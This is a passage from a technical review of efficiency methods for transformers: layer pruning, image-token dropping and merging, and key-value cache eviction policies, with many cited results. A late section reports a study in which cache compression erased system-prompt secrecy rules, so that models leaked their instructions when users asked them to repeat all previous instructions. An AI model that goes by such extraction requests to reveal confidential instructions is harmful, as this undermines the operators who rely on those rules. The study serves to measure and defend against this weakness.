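A fairer comparison is with Minitron-Width, which NVIDIA made from the same original by narrowing the layers instead of removing them, followed by the same kind of distillation. It kept 54% of the original's score on GSM8K and MATH-500, while the depth-pruned version kept 29%. On knowledge, the narrower model kept 95% and the depth-pruned one 92%. At a similar size, cutting depth therefore reduced reasoning ability much more than cutting width did. The depth-pruned model was faster, though. In tests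 by von Rad and colleagues, it processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as the original, and the narrower one processed 1.7 times as many.

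## Removing tokens by their attention scores

Attention scores are often used to choose which tokens to drop, because ordinary layers compute them anyway. Most of the research concerns images. In an image-and-text model, a transformer called the vision encoder turns the image into tokens, and a language model reads them together with the text. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that is still the standard test case, turns a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 tokens. A question about the image may add only a few dozen more, so most of the prefill work is processing image tokens.

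### Ranking the image tokens

The model case is FastV, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024). It works inside the language model and needs no training:

1. Run all tokens through the first l layers as usual.
2. At layer l, take the attention scores of every head.
3. For each image token, average the scores it receives over heads and querying tokens.
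4. Rank the image tokens by this average and keep the top K.
5. Pass only these K tokens and the text tokens on to the remaining layers.

With A_h(i, j) for the score that token i gives token j in head h, the average over H heads and M querying tokens is

s(j) = (1 / HM) · Σ_h Σ_i A_h(i, j)

A token's score depends on which other tokens' attention is counted. Chen and colleagues average over all other tokens, which favors early tokens under a causal mask. Suppose each of 640 tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. The 10th token then receives a total of 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/640, or about 4.2, while the 600th receives about 0.07, even though every token that can attend to both weights them equally. Many later methods count attention only from text tokens that come after the image, since these can all attend to every image token. *When Token Pruning is Worse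 than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FastV as ranking tokens by attention from the last text token alone, so implementations called FastV may differ from the published description.

Chen and colleagues had reason to expect that image tokens would be dispensable. On 1,000 image-and-text prompts, they measured how much attention the output tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to each part of the input. After the second layer, the system prompt received 85% of the attention, and its average token received 472 times as much as the average image token. In the first two layers, the ratio was about two. They suggest that the early layers collect the image's content into a few "anchor" tokens, and that later layers attend to these instead of to the image tokens.

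This explanation can't hold for anchors in the system prompt. In LLaVA, the system prompt comes before the image, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from attending to the image. These anchors look more like attention sinks. If image tokens score low relative to a sink, that doesn't show that the model no longer uses the image. Only pruning experiments can test that.

### The saving from dropping half the image

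Take a prompt of 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens in a model with 32 layers, and drop half of the image tokens after layer 2. The first two layers process 640 tokens each, and the other 30 process 352. Compared with the full prompt, this leaves

token-layer computations: (2 × 640 + 30 × 352) / (32 × 640) = 58%

attention pairs: (2 × 640² + 30 × 352²) / (32 × 640²) = 35%

The KV cache also shrinks to 58%.

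The overall saving is close to the first figure. Chen and colleagues estimate the operations in one layer as 4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm, where n is the number of tokens, d the length of a representation and m the width of the feed-forward sublayer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, d is 4,096 and m is 11,008, so at 640 tokens the n² term makes up only 3% of the layer's operations. After pruning, about 57% of the overall operations remain.

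Chen and colleagues report that dropping half of the image tokens after layer 2 of the 13-billion-parameter version cut operations by 45% without lowering average performance on tests that included captioning, multiple choice and reading text in pictures. On one set of questions about images, the pruned 13B model was both faster and more accurate than the intact 7B model.

### Dropping in stages, or all at once

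Xing, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PyramidDrop*, dropped different shares of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens at layers 2, 8, 16 and 24 and tested the model on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. At layer 2, which is very early, every share they tried hurt accuracy. At layer 16, dropping 90% of the image tokens caused no obvious decline, and at layer 24 the number left hardly affected accuracy.

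PyramidDrop therefore keeps the whole picture in the early layers and removes tokens in stages. With S stages of equal length and a share λ kept at the end of each, the average share of image tokens per layer is

(1 − λ^S) / (S · (1 − λ))

With four stages and λ = 0.5, the 576 tokens shrink to 288, 144 and then 72, so the stages keep an average of 47% of the tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Xing and colleagues measured an average score of 67.1 on seven tests, compared with 67.5 for the unpruned model and 66.4 for FastV, which used slightly more computation. Pruning the same way during training cut training time by 40% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a version for high-resolution pictures, with almost no change in average scores.

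A simpler rule removes every image token at one layer. *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (2024) calls this visual tokens withdrawal, or VTW. It requires no ranking, only a layer deep enough that the text tokens already contain the image information needed for the task. The best layer varies with the model and the task, and harder tasks may require keeping the image tokens for more layers.

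Comparisons of these methods usually fix the average number of image tokens per layer, and a low limit can prevent a method from working as designed. An average of 64 tokens over 32 layers allows 2,048 token-layer computations, which the full 576 tokens use up in fewer than four layers. At this average, FastV can keep only about 30 image tokens after layer 2, VTW must remove all image tokens after layer 3, and PyramidDrop loses most of its early stages. The table shows retention on LLaVA-1.5-7B, as measured by Wu and colleagues. DivPrune selects a varied set of tokens without using attention scores, so it can prune before the language model's first layer.

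| Method | Average of 192 tokens | Average of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | 96.2% | 60.9% |
| PyramidDrop | 95.9% | 72.3% |
| VTW | 83.2% | 59.3% |
| DivPrune | 97.6% | 92.4% |

Such figures depend on the setup. Xing and colleagues report 87.6% retention for PyramidDrop at 64 tokens. They used a different set of tests, but the scores also differ on the same test. On MMBench, they measured 58.8, while Wu and colleagues measured 45.9.

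### Merging similar tokens

Dropping a token discards whatever other tokens have not yet gathered from it. *Token Merging* (2022) proposes combining similar tokens instead. The method, known as ToMe, was designed for image transformers and works between the attention and feed-forward sublayers:

1. Split the tokens into two sets of about equal size.
2. For each token in the first set, find the token in the second whose key has the highest cosine similarity to its own.
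3. Merge the r most similar pairs by weighted averaging, and record how many original tokens each result represents.
4. Put the two sets back together.

Matching only across two sets makes this nearly as fast as dropping tokens at random. To keep a merged token from losing influence, later layers use what *ToSA* (2025) calls proportional attention:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + log s)

where s is the number of original tokens behind each key. Dropping one of two identical tokens reduces the attention that their shared content receives. If the software merges them instead, adding log 2 before the softmax doubles the merged token's weight, so the content keeps its full share.

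ToMe merges tokens without using the question, so it may blend details that the answer depends on. When Xing and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, retention was 89.9% at 192 tokens and 70.5% at 64, slightly below their FastV results at both budgets.

### Learned scores for text

Two methods for pruning text replace attention scores with learned ones. The saliency score that Tao and colleagues used to study redundancy requires a gradient through the whole network, which would cost more than pruning saves. Their pruning method, SDTP, therefore trains a small two-layer network to predict saliency from a token's representation. Besides the squared error of the prediction, training minimizes a ranking loss for every pair of tokens:

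log(1 + exp(−(πᵢ − πⱼ) · sign(π̂ᵢ − π̂ⱼ)))

where π is the predicted saliency and π̂ the true one. The loss is small if the network puts the pair in the right order by a wide margin. This suits pruning, where only the order decides which tokens stay. The language model's own weights don't change.

SDTP prunes at ten points in the stack and keeps 90% of the remaining tokens each time, so 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, are left at the end. It never drops the first four tokens or the most recent 10%. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, the average score of Mistral-7B fell from 42.3 to 39.8, while prefill became 1.71 times as fast. Code completion didn't get worse, but the score on questions about a single document fell from 36.7 to 32.7. Pruning reduced total response time more for longer prompts. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the time for a complete response of 128 tokens fell from 64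 to 36 seconds. With 4,000, it fell only from 3.7 to 3.4 seconds, because decoding took most of the time.

Patel, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *TokenGate*, train the selection directly on the task. A small network near the bottom of the stack gives each token a score, and only the top K continue. This creates a difficulty for training. Whether a token makes the cut is all or nothing, so a small change in its score usually changes nothing in the output, and gradient descent gets no signal. Patel and colleagues solve this by letting the scores also affect attention among the tokens that stay:

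α(i, j) = exp(z(i, j)) · g(j) / Σ exp(z(i, j′)) · g(j′)

Here z is the ordinary attention value before the softmax, g(j) is a gate value that rises with token j's score, and the sum runs over the kept tokens that i can attend to. Training raises token j's score if more attention to j would lower the prediction loss. Each training step averages the loss with all tokens kept and the loss with a randomly chosen smaller number of tokens kept, so that one model can work with many different numbers of kept tokens. LoRA adapts the rest of the model at the same time.

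TokenGate made Qwen3-1.7B produce its first output token 1.4 to 11.3 times as fast on five long-input tasks, with no loss of accuracy compared with the same model fine-tuned on full inputs. Patel and colleagues also separated two causes of the gain on questions that combine facts from several documents. At the same early layer, the trained gate chose much better tokens than FastKV, which ranks tokens by attention. The TokenGate model still beat an ordinary fine-tuned model when they selected tokens at random, so it had also learned to cope with missing tokens.

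These small models were fine-tuned on training data for the same tasks they were tested on, so it is uncertain how well a gate would choose tokens on an unfamiliar task. The prompt order also helps the gate, because the request comes before the documents and a document token's representation can already reflect the request. In LLaVA the image comes before the question, so a gate that used only an image token's vector couldn't take the question into account.

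A learned gate has another advantage on hybrid models. In Qwen3.5-2B, only every fourth layer uses full attention, and the others use a mechanism that needs less compute and produces no scores for pairs of tokens. So FastKV can prune only at the full-attention layers, but a gate can prune at any layer. At one of those layers, TokenGate matched the accuracy of full prefill and was 3.8 times as fast.

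### Scores that the software never stores

Ranking by attention also fits badly with how modern software computes attention. FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel, processes the scores block by block in the chip's fast memory and never writes the full table of scores to main memory. Averaging over all querying tokens requires that full table. With 32 heads, the table for a single layer has 13 million entries at 640 tokens, which is manageable, but 320 billion at 100,000 tokens, which take up 640 GB at two bytes each.

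Using only the instruction's last token as the query avoids this. Xing and colleagues take its query vector and the image tokens' keys from the normal computation and multiply them separately, which produces only 3.2 million numbers for 100,000 tokens. *When Attention Collapses* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes that token's attention outside the model's layers. Only methods that need scores from many querying tokens are incompatible with FlashAttention, although Wu and colleagues say this of attention-based methods in general.

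The conflict with FlashAttention may matter little in practice for one picture and a short question. Wu and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5-7B on TextVQA and found that FastV, keeping an average of 64 tokens, cut operations by 72% but response time only from 272 to 202 milliseconds. DART, which removes near-duplicate tokens and works with FlashAttention, cut it to 201 milliseconds.

### Attention against random choice

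Ranking tokens is worthwhile only if it works better than choosing them at random. Wu and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by removing 90% of the image tokens at one layer at a time, using either several published methods or random selection. From about layer 16 on, none of the methods did better than random selection. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer and stronger model, random selection did as well as the methods after layer 21 on MME, a general test of image understanding, and after layer 24 on TextVQA.

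To find out why, they measured what each image token contributes at each depth. They removed all other image tokens at layer i, recorded the probability of the correct first word of the answer, and then removed the last image token as well:

information = p(with only this image token) − p(with no image tokens)

Up to about layer 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, informative tokens clustered on the relevant objects, and most pruning methods kept more of the information than random choice did. The differences between tokens then shrank, and by layer 16 every token's information was close to zero. Ranking fails at that depth because the tokens barely differ in information, which is a less serious flaw than attention picking the wrong tokens. But at layer 14, random choice already retained more information than any of the methods.

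The measure tests tokens one at a time, so it would miss patches that help only together, such as those that show the letters of a word. Wu and colleagues support the measure by showing that keeping only the most informative tokens gives higher scores than the unpruned model's. However, they used the correct answer to identify these tokens, so some improvement was to be expected.

Removing all image tokens at once is a more direct test. Wu and colleagues call the depth from which this does no harm the information horizon:

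| Model | General questions (ScienceQA, MME, POPE) | Reading text (TextVQA, OCRBench) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers | About layer 15 | About layer 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 layers | About layer 20 | About layer 27 |

The stronger model uses its image tokens into deeper layers, and almost to the last layer when the task requires reading text. The claim that deep layers don't use image tokens is therefore mostly true of an older model answering easy questions.

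Wu and colleagues propose pruning visual tokens with an existing method in early layers and at random in deep ones. Under a fixed average budget, cutting more tokens in the deep layers allows the early layers to keep more, which probably explains most of the benefit. With FastV in the early layers and an average of 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance retention rose from 60.9% to 77.8%, whether the deep layers kept a few random tokens or none. Keeping some tokens in the deep layers did help Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With half of the tokens retained and DART in the early layers, its TextVQA accuracy was 82.7% with random pruning in the deep layers and 76.3% with all visual tokens removed there.

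### Weak signals in the language model's early layers

Ranking thus matters most in the layers before the horizon, but scores from the earliest of these layers are a poor guide to which tokens matter later. In *DIPrune*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed image tokens through a 32-layer LLaVA model and found that about 47% of those important at the last layer had low scores in shallow layers. Nearly half of the 20 highest-ranked tokens at layer 2 kept high ranks in later layers. Yang and colleagues call this early inertial bias and argue that many such tokens show generic features irrelevant to the question. In one example, where the question asks what kind of bar a picture advertises, the region with the answer got little attention at layer 2 and gained it only by layer 12.

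The 47% figure shows that early and late attention scores disagree, but it doesn't show how many of the tokens with low early scores the model needed. Yang and colleagues seem to identify important tokens by the last layer's attention, but Wu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B no longer needed image tokens well before that layer.

DIPrune adds a token's recent rise in rank to its current rank, so that a token whose rank is rising can be kept. It prunes at layer 10 by default, and with 192 tokens kept, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 99.9% of its performance. Some of this success may come from waiting until layer 10 to prune.

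Averaging scores over heads can also cause errors. Suppose one of 32 heads gives the answer's patch a score of 0.30 and the others give it 0.001, while a patch of background gets 0.02 from every head. The averages are 0.010 and 0.020, so the background patch ranks higher. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*, found that this problem occurs in practice. To find heads that focus sharply on part of the picture, they measured how much each head's scores from the main words of the question vary across image tokens. They averaged over only the top 6 of 32 heads, then cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens from 576 to 16 at a single layer. On POPE, which checks whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there, using the selected heads instead of all of them raised the F1 score by 13.7 points when the cut was made at layer 7.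 The advantage faded in the middle and deep layers, where the choice of tokens matters less.

A head with high variance could still be focusing sharply on irrelevant tokens. But the large gain at layer 7 suggests that the early layers contain a better signal than the average over all heads gives.

### Inside the vision encoder

Pruning in the vision encoder saves more computation, because the pruned tokens never reach the language model. But the encoder doesn't receive the user's question. Its attention scores usually come from a summary token called the class token, and they indicate what stands out in the picture rather than what is relevant to the question.

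These scores also change with depth. *Shallow to Deep* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder's attention at layer 3 as chaotic and often directed at padding and edges. By layer 9 it settled on the main objects, and by layer 15 it had gathered on a few "hub" tokens. The paper compared pruning by attention throughout the encoder with pruning only after the shallow layers, keeping the final number of tokens the same. Pruning only after the shallow layers raised retention from 95.4% to 96.1% at 192 tokens and from 90.5% to 91.0% at 64. The gains are small but appeared in all four tests at all three token budgets.

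"Chaotic" may be too strong a word, since Zhang and colleagues also found that shallow attention agreed closely with a standard edge detector (a similarity of about 0.8). However, edges are a poor guide to which object matters. Zhang and colleagues' method scores shallow tokens mainly by how sharply their features vary along the sequence, which matched edges even more closely, and switches to smoothed attention in the middle layers.

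In the encoder's deep layers, the problem is duplication. Wang and colleagues took each token's nearest neighbors by feature similarity and compared the spread of their attention scores with the spread over the whole picture:

C = 1 − σ(local) / σ(global)

If the scores vary by 0.02 among neighbors and by 0.10 overall, C is 0.8. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, C was low in the shallow layers and much higher in the deep ones, so similar tokens there had similar scores. Ranking tokens by score then tends to keep a whole group of near-duplicates or none of it. In a photograph of a dog beside a small sign, sixty patches of fur might all rank above the three patches that show the sign's text.

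To avoid this, Wang and colleagues select tokens that are far apart. They start with one token and repeatedly add the candidate with the smallest total repulsion,

U(v) = Σ 1 / (d(v, w) + ε)

where d is the squared distance to each token w already selected and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The language model then reads the selected tokens, and at layer 16 it keeps the third that get the most attention from the last token of the instruction. For an average of 128 tokens, 192 enter the language model and 64 remain after layer 16. LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 99.4% of its performance this way, and 98.0% with an average of 64. The varied selection probably deserves most of the credit, since layer 16 is about where Wu and colleagues found attention no better than chance.

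Similarity is also a better criterion than attention for removing tokens in the encoder's early layers. In *Similarity-Aware Token Pruning*, Jeddi, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of removing 40% of the tokens from one layer of several image transformers: dropping those with low attention, dropping those similar to others, merging similar ones, and dropping at random. Dropping similar tokens reduced accuracy the least in early layers, but all four methods did about equally well in later ones.

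That result partly conflicts with an older paper, *PPT* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which found that importance scores vary more between tokens in deeper layers. PPT merges similar tokens when the variance is low, mostly in early layers, and drops low-scoring tokens when it is high. After fine-tuning, a small image classifier kept its full accuracy of 79.8% with 37% fewer operations. Both studies support using similarity in early layers, but they differ on whether to merge similar tokens or drop them.

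### Which criterion suits which depth

The table gives the criterion with the best support at each depth. The boundaries come mostly from LLaVA-1.5 and lie deeper in stronger models.

| Part of the model | Depth | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Early layers | Similarity to other tokens, or no pruning |
| Vision encoder | Middle layers | Attention from the class token |
| Vision encoder | Output | Variety among the tokens kept |
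| Language model | Early layers | A trained gate (tested on text), or attention from selected heads |
| Language model | Middle layers, before the horizon | Attention from the question, preferably with its change over layers |
| Language model | Beyond the horizon | None: drop at random or withdraw all image tokens |

For easy questions, it may be better to wait until the horizon and then remove all the image tokens. In the example with 576 image and 64 text tokens, removing all the image tokens after layer 16 leaves 55% of token-layer computations, slightly less than the 58% that remain when FastV drops half of them after layer 2. Waiting also avoids relying on early attention scores.

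When the model has to read text in the picture, waiting until it no longer needs the image tokens saves much less computation. Withdrawing them after layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B leaves 78% of the computations, and for the same prompt, withdrawing them after layer 27 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B would leave 97%. To save a lot on such tasks, image tokens must be dropped while the model still needs some of them, and a wrong choice can then remove the word the user asked about.

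## Evicting tokens from the key-value cache

With eviction, the model processes the whole prompt before the software deletes any cache entries, but the deletions can still affect the output. According to *KV-Rescue* (2026), later decoding steps can't use an evicted entry unless the software recomputes it or retrieves it from elsewhere.

In each layer, the software has to choose b of the n entries to keep, and the best choice keeps the attention output closest to that of the full cache. Suppose the evicted entries would have received a share m of a query's attention. With v_kept and v_evicted for the attention-weighted averages of the two groups' values,

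output with the full cache = (1 − m) · v_kept + m · v_evicted

output after eviction = v_kept

error = m · (v_kept − v_evicted)

The second line follows because the softmax makes the remaining scores add up to 1 again. Eviction does little harm if the evicted entries would have received little attention, or if their values resemble those that remain. Most policies consider only the first condition, and *AvoKV-E* (2026) criticizes them for overlooking what an entry contains.

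There are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 of 100 entries, and m depends on queries the model hasn't produced yet. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) calls an exact solution at every decoding step infeasible, so eviction policies rely on simple rules.

### Attention sinks

The simplest rule is to keep only the most recent entries, but it fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 entries. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

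The first tokens are attention sinks. A head's attention scores must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to direct this attention to the first tokens because all later tokens can attend to them. The content of the first tokens hardly matters. When line breaks replaced the original first four, perplexity was 5.60.

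The error formula shows why losing a sink is so damaging. Suppose a sink receives 75% of a head's attention and has a value vector close to zero. With the full cache, the head's output is about a quarter of the other values' average. Without the sink, the other entries receive all the attention, and the output is four times as large. The 75% share is realistic, since *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (Garcia, 2026) measured about that much for the first token in a pilot with 30 examples on Qwen2.5-3B.

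Models differ in how much they depend on sinks. With a cache of 4,096 entries, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 3,360 without the first tokens, 11.9 with one of them and 9.6 with four. For Falcon-7B, restoring the first token lowered perplexity only from 17.9 to 12.1. Xiao and colleagues suspect that many models need several sinks because their training texts didn't all start with the same token. When they trained a 160-million-parameter model with a special token at the start of every text, it needed only that token as a sink.

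### Five eviction policies

The five best-known policies differ mainly in the signal used to predict whether an entry will matter. Here α(t, i) is the attention score between query t and entry i in one head.

- StreamingLLM, the policy of Xiao and colleagues, keeps the first four entries and the most recent ones. It assumes that the model will not need anything in between.
- H2O, from Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*, keeps recent entries and those with the highest total attention so far, Σ α(t, i) over all past queries t. It assumes that entries that have drawn attention will continue to do so.
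- SnapKV, from Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, sums α(t, i) only over the last few tokens of the prompt, and keeps the highest totals and those last tokens. It assumes that the end of the prompt attends to the same entries that the answer will need.
- TOVA, from Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, looks only at the latest query and drops the entry with the lowest α(t, i), averaged over the heads of a layer. It assumes that the next queries will resemble this one.
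- K-Norm, from Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, keeps the entries whose keys have the smallest norm. It assumes that short keys draw the most attention.

The three attention-based rules can all disagree. The table shows invented scores that three entries receive from four successive queries.

| Entry | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Sum of all four | Sum of the last two |
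|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the cache has room for only one of these entries, H2O keeps A based on total attention, SnapKV with a two-query window keeps B, and TOVA keeps C.

SnapKV also smooths the scores over neighboring positions before ranking them. Li and colleagues explain that without this step, SnapKV might keep only the country code of a phone number, and the model would hallucinate the rest.

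K-Norm keeps the tokens whose keys have the smallest norms, which is surprising because a longer key can produce a larger dot product with a query. Devoto and colleagues found that short keys have a few large entries and many near zero. They suspect that the large entries line up with a direction that many queries share, which resembles an attention sink. The correlation between short keys and high attention was weak in the first two layers of Llama 2 7B, so K-Norm leaves those layers uncompressed by default. The policy needs no attention scores and therefore works with FlashAttention, but it can't account for a question that comes later.

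How much a policy can evict depends on the task. With one-eighth of the cache, TOVA stayed within 0.4 points of the full model's perplexity on books. For questions about scientific papers, which depend on specific details, it needed half of the cache to come within one point of the full model's F1 score. The models in these tests had about 7 billion parameters and read at most 4,096 tokens.

### Fixed prefixes and decoding

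When eviction runs once on a fixed prefix, a policy can score earlier tokens by the attention they receive from later parts of the prefix. During decoding, it has to choose which tokens to evict before the later text exists.

Even with a fixed prefix, users' questions may be unknown when tokens are evicted. Li and colleagues found that the important positions in a document changed with the question. SnapKV worked about equally well with the question before or after the document, but the question has to be in the prompt. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) measured how much the attention queries in the prompt differ from those during decoding. Estimating the decoding queries in advance helped more when the difference was larger.

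Decoding is the harder case for reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens to answer a short question. *AvoKV-E* warns that a wrong eviction can make such a model repeat finished work, get stuck in a loop or never reach an answer. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, tested whether using scores to choose which entries to keep prevents these failures better than choosing at random. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on math problems, which was 93.9% with the full cache. With eviction, each head kept 1,024 entries, about a quarter of a typical solution. R-KV combines SnapKV's score with a penalty for keys that resemble others.

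| Policy | Prompt can be evicted | Prompt always kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent entries | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| Random entries | 45.9% | 87.4% |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% |

Most of the difference in performance between these policies came from how much of the prompt they happened to keep. When all of them kept the whole prompt, evicting other tokens at random worked best. Wang and colleagues explain that the question appears only once, whereas a model writing out its reasoning keeps restating the results it still uses.

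Random eviction also keeps a different sample of tokens for each head. Wang and colleagues planted a made-up fact in the text and varied how many of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept it. The model recalled the fact at most 3% of the time when only one head kept it, 60% when the two best heads did, and 99% when all eight did.

Random eviction depends on this redundancy. When a passcode appeared only once, long before the question about it, random eviction always lost it, while R-KV recovered it 84% of the time. A contract or a medical record may contain many details that appear only once. Even the best policy in the table lowered the model's accuracy by 6.5 points.

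Garcia found a similar need to protect some tokens when models answer questions about documents. On six models, seven policies all scored below 0.064 on F1 when they could evict any part of the prompt. One of them, modeled on StreamingLLM, scored this low even though it kept the first four tokens. Reserving 10% of the cache for the start of the text and another 10% for the end restored 69 to 90% of full-cache performance on seven models, with 256 of about 1,920 entries kept. Protecting sinks alone may therefore keep perplexity low without preserving a model's ability to answer questions.

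### When some instructions disappear

The prompt is thus the riskiest part of the cache to compress, and the system prompt is the part that providers reuse most. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen and colleagues applied the five policies to the instructions given to Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used the 541 prompts in a modified version of IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as answering in a certain language. They compressed only the instructions, and did so once, before the model answered.

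With StreamingLLM, the model stopped following some kinds of instructions much sooner than others as compression increased. Under light compression, Llama3 almost always answered in the requested language, even when the prompt contained several instructions, but this ability deteriorated quickly as more of the cache was evicted. Chen and colleagues also ranked the kinds of instructions by accuracy, and the ranking diverged from the uncompressed model's sooner for prompts with several instructions than for prompts with one. Some instructions are evidently harder to preserve than others, but that alone can't explain why combining them changes the pattern. The results also varied between the two models and among the five eviction policies.

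To see what this could mean in practice, they built system prompts from two parts. The directive was an ordinary IFEval instruction. The defense told the model not to disclose its instructions and to answer any request for them with a fixed refusal. In one test, the user made a request to which the directive applied. In the other, the user asked the model to repeat all previous instructions. Chen and colleagues measured leakage with ROUGE-L recall:

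leakage = (longest run of words, gaps allowed, that directive and answer share in the same order) / (length of the directive)

If an answer reproduces 16 of a directive's 20 words in order, leakage is 0.8.

When the defense came first, the models mostly kept following the directive even under heavy compression. Leakage was low while the cache was nearly complete, but rose as more entries were evicted, very sharply with StreamingLLM. At the highest compression, it fell again because the models had lost the text they would have leaked. Leakage was therefore greatest at intermediate compression, when a model had lost the instruction to keep the text secret but still had the text. A provider who checked only whether the model still did its assigned task would have missed most of this leakage.

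When the directive came first, the models stopped following it much sooner. The reversal was not exact, and the effect again depended on the policy and the model.

### Unequal shares

The main cause is that eviction policies keep a larger share of some instructions than of others. If a 100-token defense (the instruction not to disclose) is followed by a 100-token directive, and the cache has room for half of the entries, StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 96. That is 4% of the defense and 96% of the directive.

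Chen and colleagues measured these shares. StreamingLLM and SnapKV had an especially strong bias toward the later instruction. SnapKV uses the last tokens of the prompt to select what to keep, and those tokens belong to that instruction. H2O also favored later text in this test. Early tokens have more time to accumulate attention, but the version Chen and colleagues used divides each token's total by the number of tokens that could have attended to it. Tokens attend more to their neighbors, so early tokens receive little attention from the many distant tokens after them, which lowers their averages.

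TOVA tended to keep more of the defense whichever part came first. Chen and colleagues suggest that the defense's commanding tone gives it more weight, but they didn't test this. K-Norm kept slightly more of the earlier text and came closest to keeping equal shares, but instruction following was still poor and leakage was high. Keeping equal shares is therefore not enough if a policy evicts the wrong tokens within each instruction, since losing a single "not" can reverse the instruction's meaning.

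### Protecting and balancing instructions

Chen and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. The first is a whitelist of tokens that the policy may not evict. They protected the words telling the model not to disclose its instructions and to give the fixed refusal, then let the policy fill the rest of the budget as usual, so the total number of entries stayed the same.

The second remedy, fair eviction, keeps an equal share of each instruction. For instructions X and Y with n_X and n_Y tokens, of which the policy keeps b_X and b_Y, the condition is

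b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

The policy then picks the best entries within each instruction separately. In SnapKV, H2O and TOVA, only attention from tokens of the same instruction counts toward an entry's score. In the StreamingLLM example, the cache would hold 51 tokens of the defense and 49 of the directive.

Chen and colleagues scored each remedy by averaging its gain in accuracy on the directive and its reduction in leakage. The table shows this score with the defense first, averaged over settings that keep 30 to 60% of the cache.

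| Policy | Llama3, whitelist | Qwen2.5, whitelist | Llama3, fair | Qwen2.5, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

A score of 0.22 could mean that leakage fell by 0.44 while accuracy stayed the same. StreamingLLM, which had one of the strongest biases, gained the most. Several of the smaller gains, such as H2O's 0.006 ± 0.013, are no larger than their reported margins of variation. Fair eviction makes K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen2.5 when the average also includes lighter compression.

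Both remedies depend on information that a general eviction policy lacks. To write a whitelist, someone must know which words matter, and here the researchers knew what the user would ask. Fair eviction requires knowing where each instruction begins and ends, and it treats all instructions as equally important. Chen and colleagues also tried budgets between the usual and fair ones. With StreamingLLM, fair eviction was among the best available tradeoffs between leakage and accuracy in 75% of the settings, compared with 45% for the usual policy.

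The experiments covered only fixed prefixes, and most of the system prompts were short. Prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words gave similar results. At 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models leaked the prompt even without compression, so the test could not measure how much eviction added to the leakage. Still, the findings suggest that any safety rule in a system prompt, including one about when to refuse, could disappear in the same way.

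Leaving the system prompt uncompressed may often be the better choice. In Llama 3 8B, a system prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 0.26 GB of cache, and evicting 70% of it saves 0.18 GB. If all requests share one copy, that saving is small compared with the model's 16 GB of weights. The saving becomes substantial only if the server stores a separate copy for each of many requests.

*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) sets a statistical limit on how often eviction may make a request's result worse than it would be with the full cache. This limit is more informative than an average score, but because it applies across all requests, it could still allow frequent failures on a rare type of request, such as attempts to extract the system prompt.

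### Measured gains and serving software

Eviction speeds up a server mainly by letting it process more requests at once. Wang and colleagues measured the speedup in the serving engine vLLM on one NVIDIA H200 chip. They sent it 128 requests, each with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and an output of 32,000, and limited the cache to 2,048 entries per head. Evicting entries at random, except those from the prompt, raised the throughput of Qwen3-4B from 1,296 to 2,046 tokens per second (1.6 times) and that of Qwen3-32B from 346 to 923 (2.7 times).

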